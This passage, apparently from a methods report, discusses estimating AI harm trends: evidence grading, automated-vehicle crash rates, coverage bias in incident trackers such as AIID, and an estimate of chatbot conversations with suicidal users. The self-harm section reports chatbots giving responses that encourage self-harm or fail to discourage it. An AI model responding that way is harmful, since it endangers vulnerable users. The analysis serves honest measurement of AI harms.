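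3. **Grade the evidence.** Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Tier 2 combines partial sources. Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst abstains. The result gets the grade of its weakest part.
4. **State the uncertainty** of each estimate as a factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% interval from 2 million to 8 million. A simulation then draws thousands of values from these intervals to see how often each conclusion follows.
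5. **Classify the trend, or abstain.** If exposure is growing, the trend is "escalating" when harm per exposure is rising and "mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is shrinking, the labels are "concentrating" and "receding". Anything too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

It is useful to let analysts abstain, because under pressure they can usually produce a number even when the evidence is weak. Mengesha and colleagues abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. They abstained on data breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks at large financial firms. In the best available dataset, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mostly to changes in who contributed data, and had no way of counting failed attacks.

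They also declined to estimate wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, because nobody records how many searches state and local police run. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposed database of failures by AI agents, avoids all claims about prevalence.

Where good data exist, the procedure gives a clearer answer. US regulators recorded 537 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, under a rule that requires companies to report them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which they extrapolated, partly from milestones that the operator Waymo had announced.

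### Chatbots and self-harm

The team's main case, on how chatbots respond to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, is much harder. The unit is a conversation. A response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it is serious, but most conversations with such a response probably did not lead to an injury or a death.

AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Taken alone, these can't show a trend even by the team's own rules, which call for abstention if either period has fewer than three full matches. No authoritative source counts such conversations either, so the team combined partial sources (Tier 2):

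- **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT had between 75% and 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots. For January 2024, that gives 140 × 0.18 / 0.75, or 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. By December 2025 there were about 243 million.
- **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to every chatbot and month to get the yearly totals in the table.
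- **Bad responses.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the team estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
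| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The team classifies this trend as "mitigating". That label could mislead a reader who doesn't see the table, because by these estimates 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

#### How certain the classification is

With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave weights of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. These weights aren't simple probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give a probability of about 82% that the rate fell while use grew, and 14% that both rose.

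The factors of 2 and 1.5 are the team's rough judgments. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but they aren't, because the team calculated the bad conversations as a share of all the relevant ones. If the team overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high by the same proportion and the rate doesn't change. The uncertainty about the rate comes almost entirely from the percentages of bad responses.

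#### Reliance on one company

Those percentages all come from OpenAI, and the estimated rate in any month is its figure for the default model at the time. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is therefore essentially OpenAI's report that its newer models did better in its own tests. This may well be true, but the user statistics add no independent support for it. The AIID evidence also relies partly on OpenAI, since one of the 12 incidents for 2025 is based on the company's statement about users with suicidal thoughts.

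OpenAI's tests also used "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide. Chatbots probably do better in easier ones, so 60% is likely too high for relevant conversations as a whole. That would make the estimated number of bad conversations too high in both years.

The assumption that every other chatbot improved on the same dates as ChatGPT is hard to believe. If the others had stayed at 60% throughout, the overall rate for 2025 would have been a little over 40%, with about 5 million bad conversations. The rate would still have fallen, so the conclusion holds even in that case, though it could be wrong for particular groups. Mengesha and colleagues note that companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, and that most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers.

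Annual totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily, the team's inputs imply roughly 640,000 bad conversations in July and 130,000 in December. The apparent increase in harm would then have been a rise followed by a steep fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such reversals within a period.

The case supports the conclusion that use grew quickly and that ChatGPT probably became less likely to respond badly. The total of 4 million gives only a rough sense of scale. A better estimate would require independent researchers to test several companies' chatbots with the same conversations every few months, and the companies to publish how often such conversations occur.

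### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because stable biases cancel when comparing two periods measured in the same way. This is true as long as the probability of a harm being recorded stays the same. Suppose harms rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a year and the tracker records 1% of them each year. Its count rises from 100 to 120, which gives the correct 20% increase even though 99% of harms are missing.

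Now suppose press attention doubles, so that the tracker records 2% of harms in the second year. The same 12,000 harms produce 240 records, an apparent rise of 140%. If harms had instead fallen to 8,000, there would be 160 records, a rise of 60% even though harms fell by 20%.

Dividing by exposure doesn't correct for coverage bias. If use grew by half while actual harms fell from 10,000 to 8,000 and recorded harms rose by 60%, the true rate of harm would fall by 47%, but the recorded rate would rise by 7%.

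Even if the bias stays the same in every country, it can distort the total. Suppose a tracker always records 5% of harms in the United States and 0.5% in India. In the first year, each country has 1,000 harms, so the tracker records 50 in the United States and 5 in India. In the second year, the United States has 900 harms and India has 2,000, so the tracker records 45 and 10. The recorded total is 55 in both years, although actual harms rose by 45%. This could easily happen as AI use spreads to countries that trackers cover badly.

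Official data can also be incomplete. *Death and disappearance*, a study of US state prisons, suggests that a steep fall in recorded mortality came partly from states reporting fewer of their deaths to the federal government. In the three states it checked, the federal data had significantly fewer deaths than the states' own reports.

#### A test against mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested whether AIID follows a real trend. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so the researchers compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). Allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. AIID reflected only two of the five shifts in the level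 of California's collisions.

This is a hard test for AIID, which never had more than four such incidents in a month, so chance would weaken any correlation. AIID also includes incidents outside California and leaves out most minor bumps, so the two series could differ even if the probability of AIID including a given incident never changed. Still, nobody could have worked out the trend in California's collisions from AIID.

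#### How much change would explain a trend

When nobody knows whether the chance of recording a harm changed, an analyst can calculate how much it would have had to change to explain the whole trend. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 under a heading about the acceleration of documented harm. If the true annual number of harms had stayed the same, the chance of recording one would have had to grow 2.4-fold to match the growth in the count, for example from 1% to 2.4%.

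*The Watchtower Imperative* calls the counts severe underestimates, but this is a claim about their size and doesn't rule out such a change. AI use grew rapidly over those years, so some of the increase is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

A researcher could audit the tracker by collecting confirmed cases from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as court records, and checking what share of each year's cases the tracker contains. If it contained 15 of 300 cases from 2024 and 30 of 300 from 2025, the probability that it includes a harm that reaches court would have roughly doubled. If its count of these harms also doubled, that would not be evidence that they had become more common.
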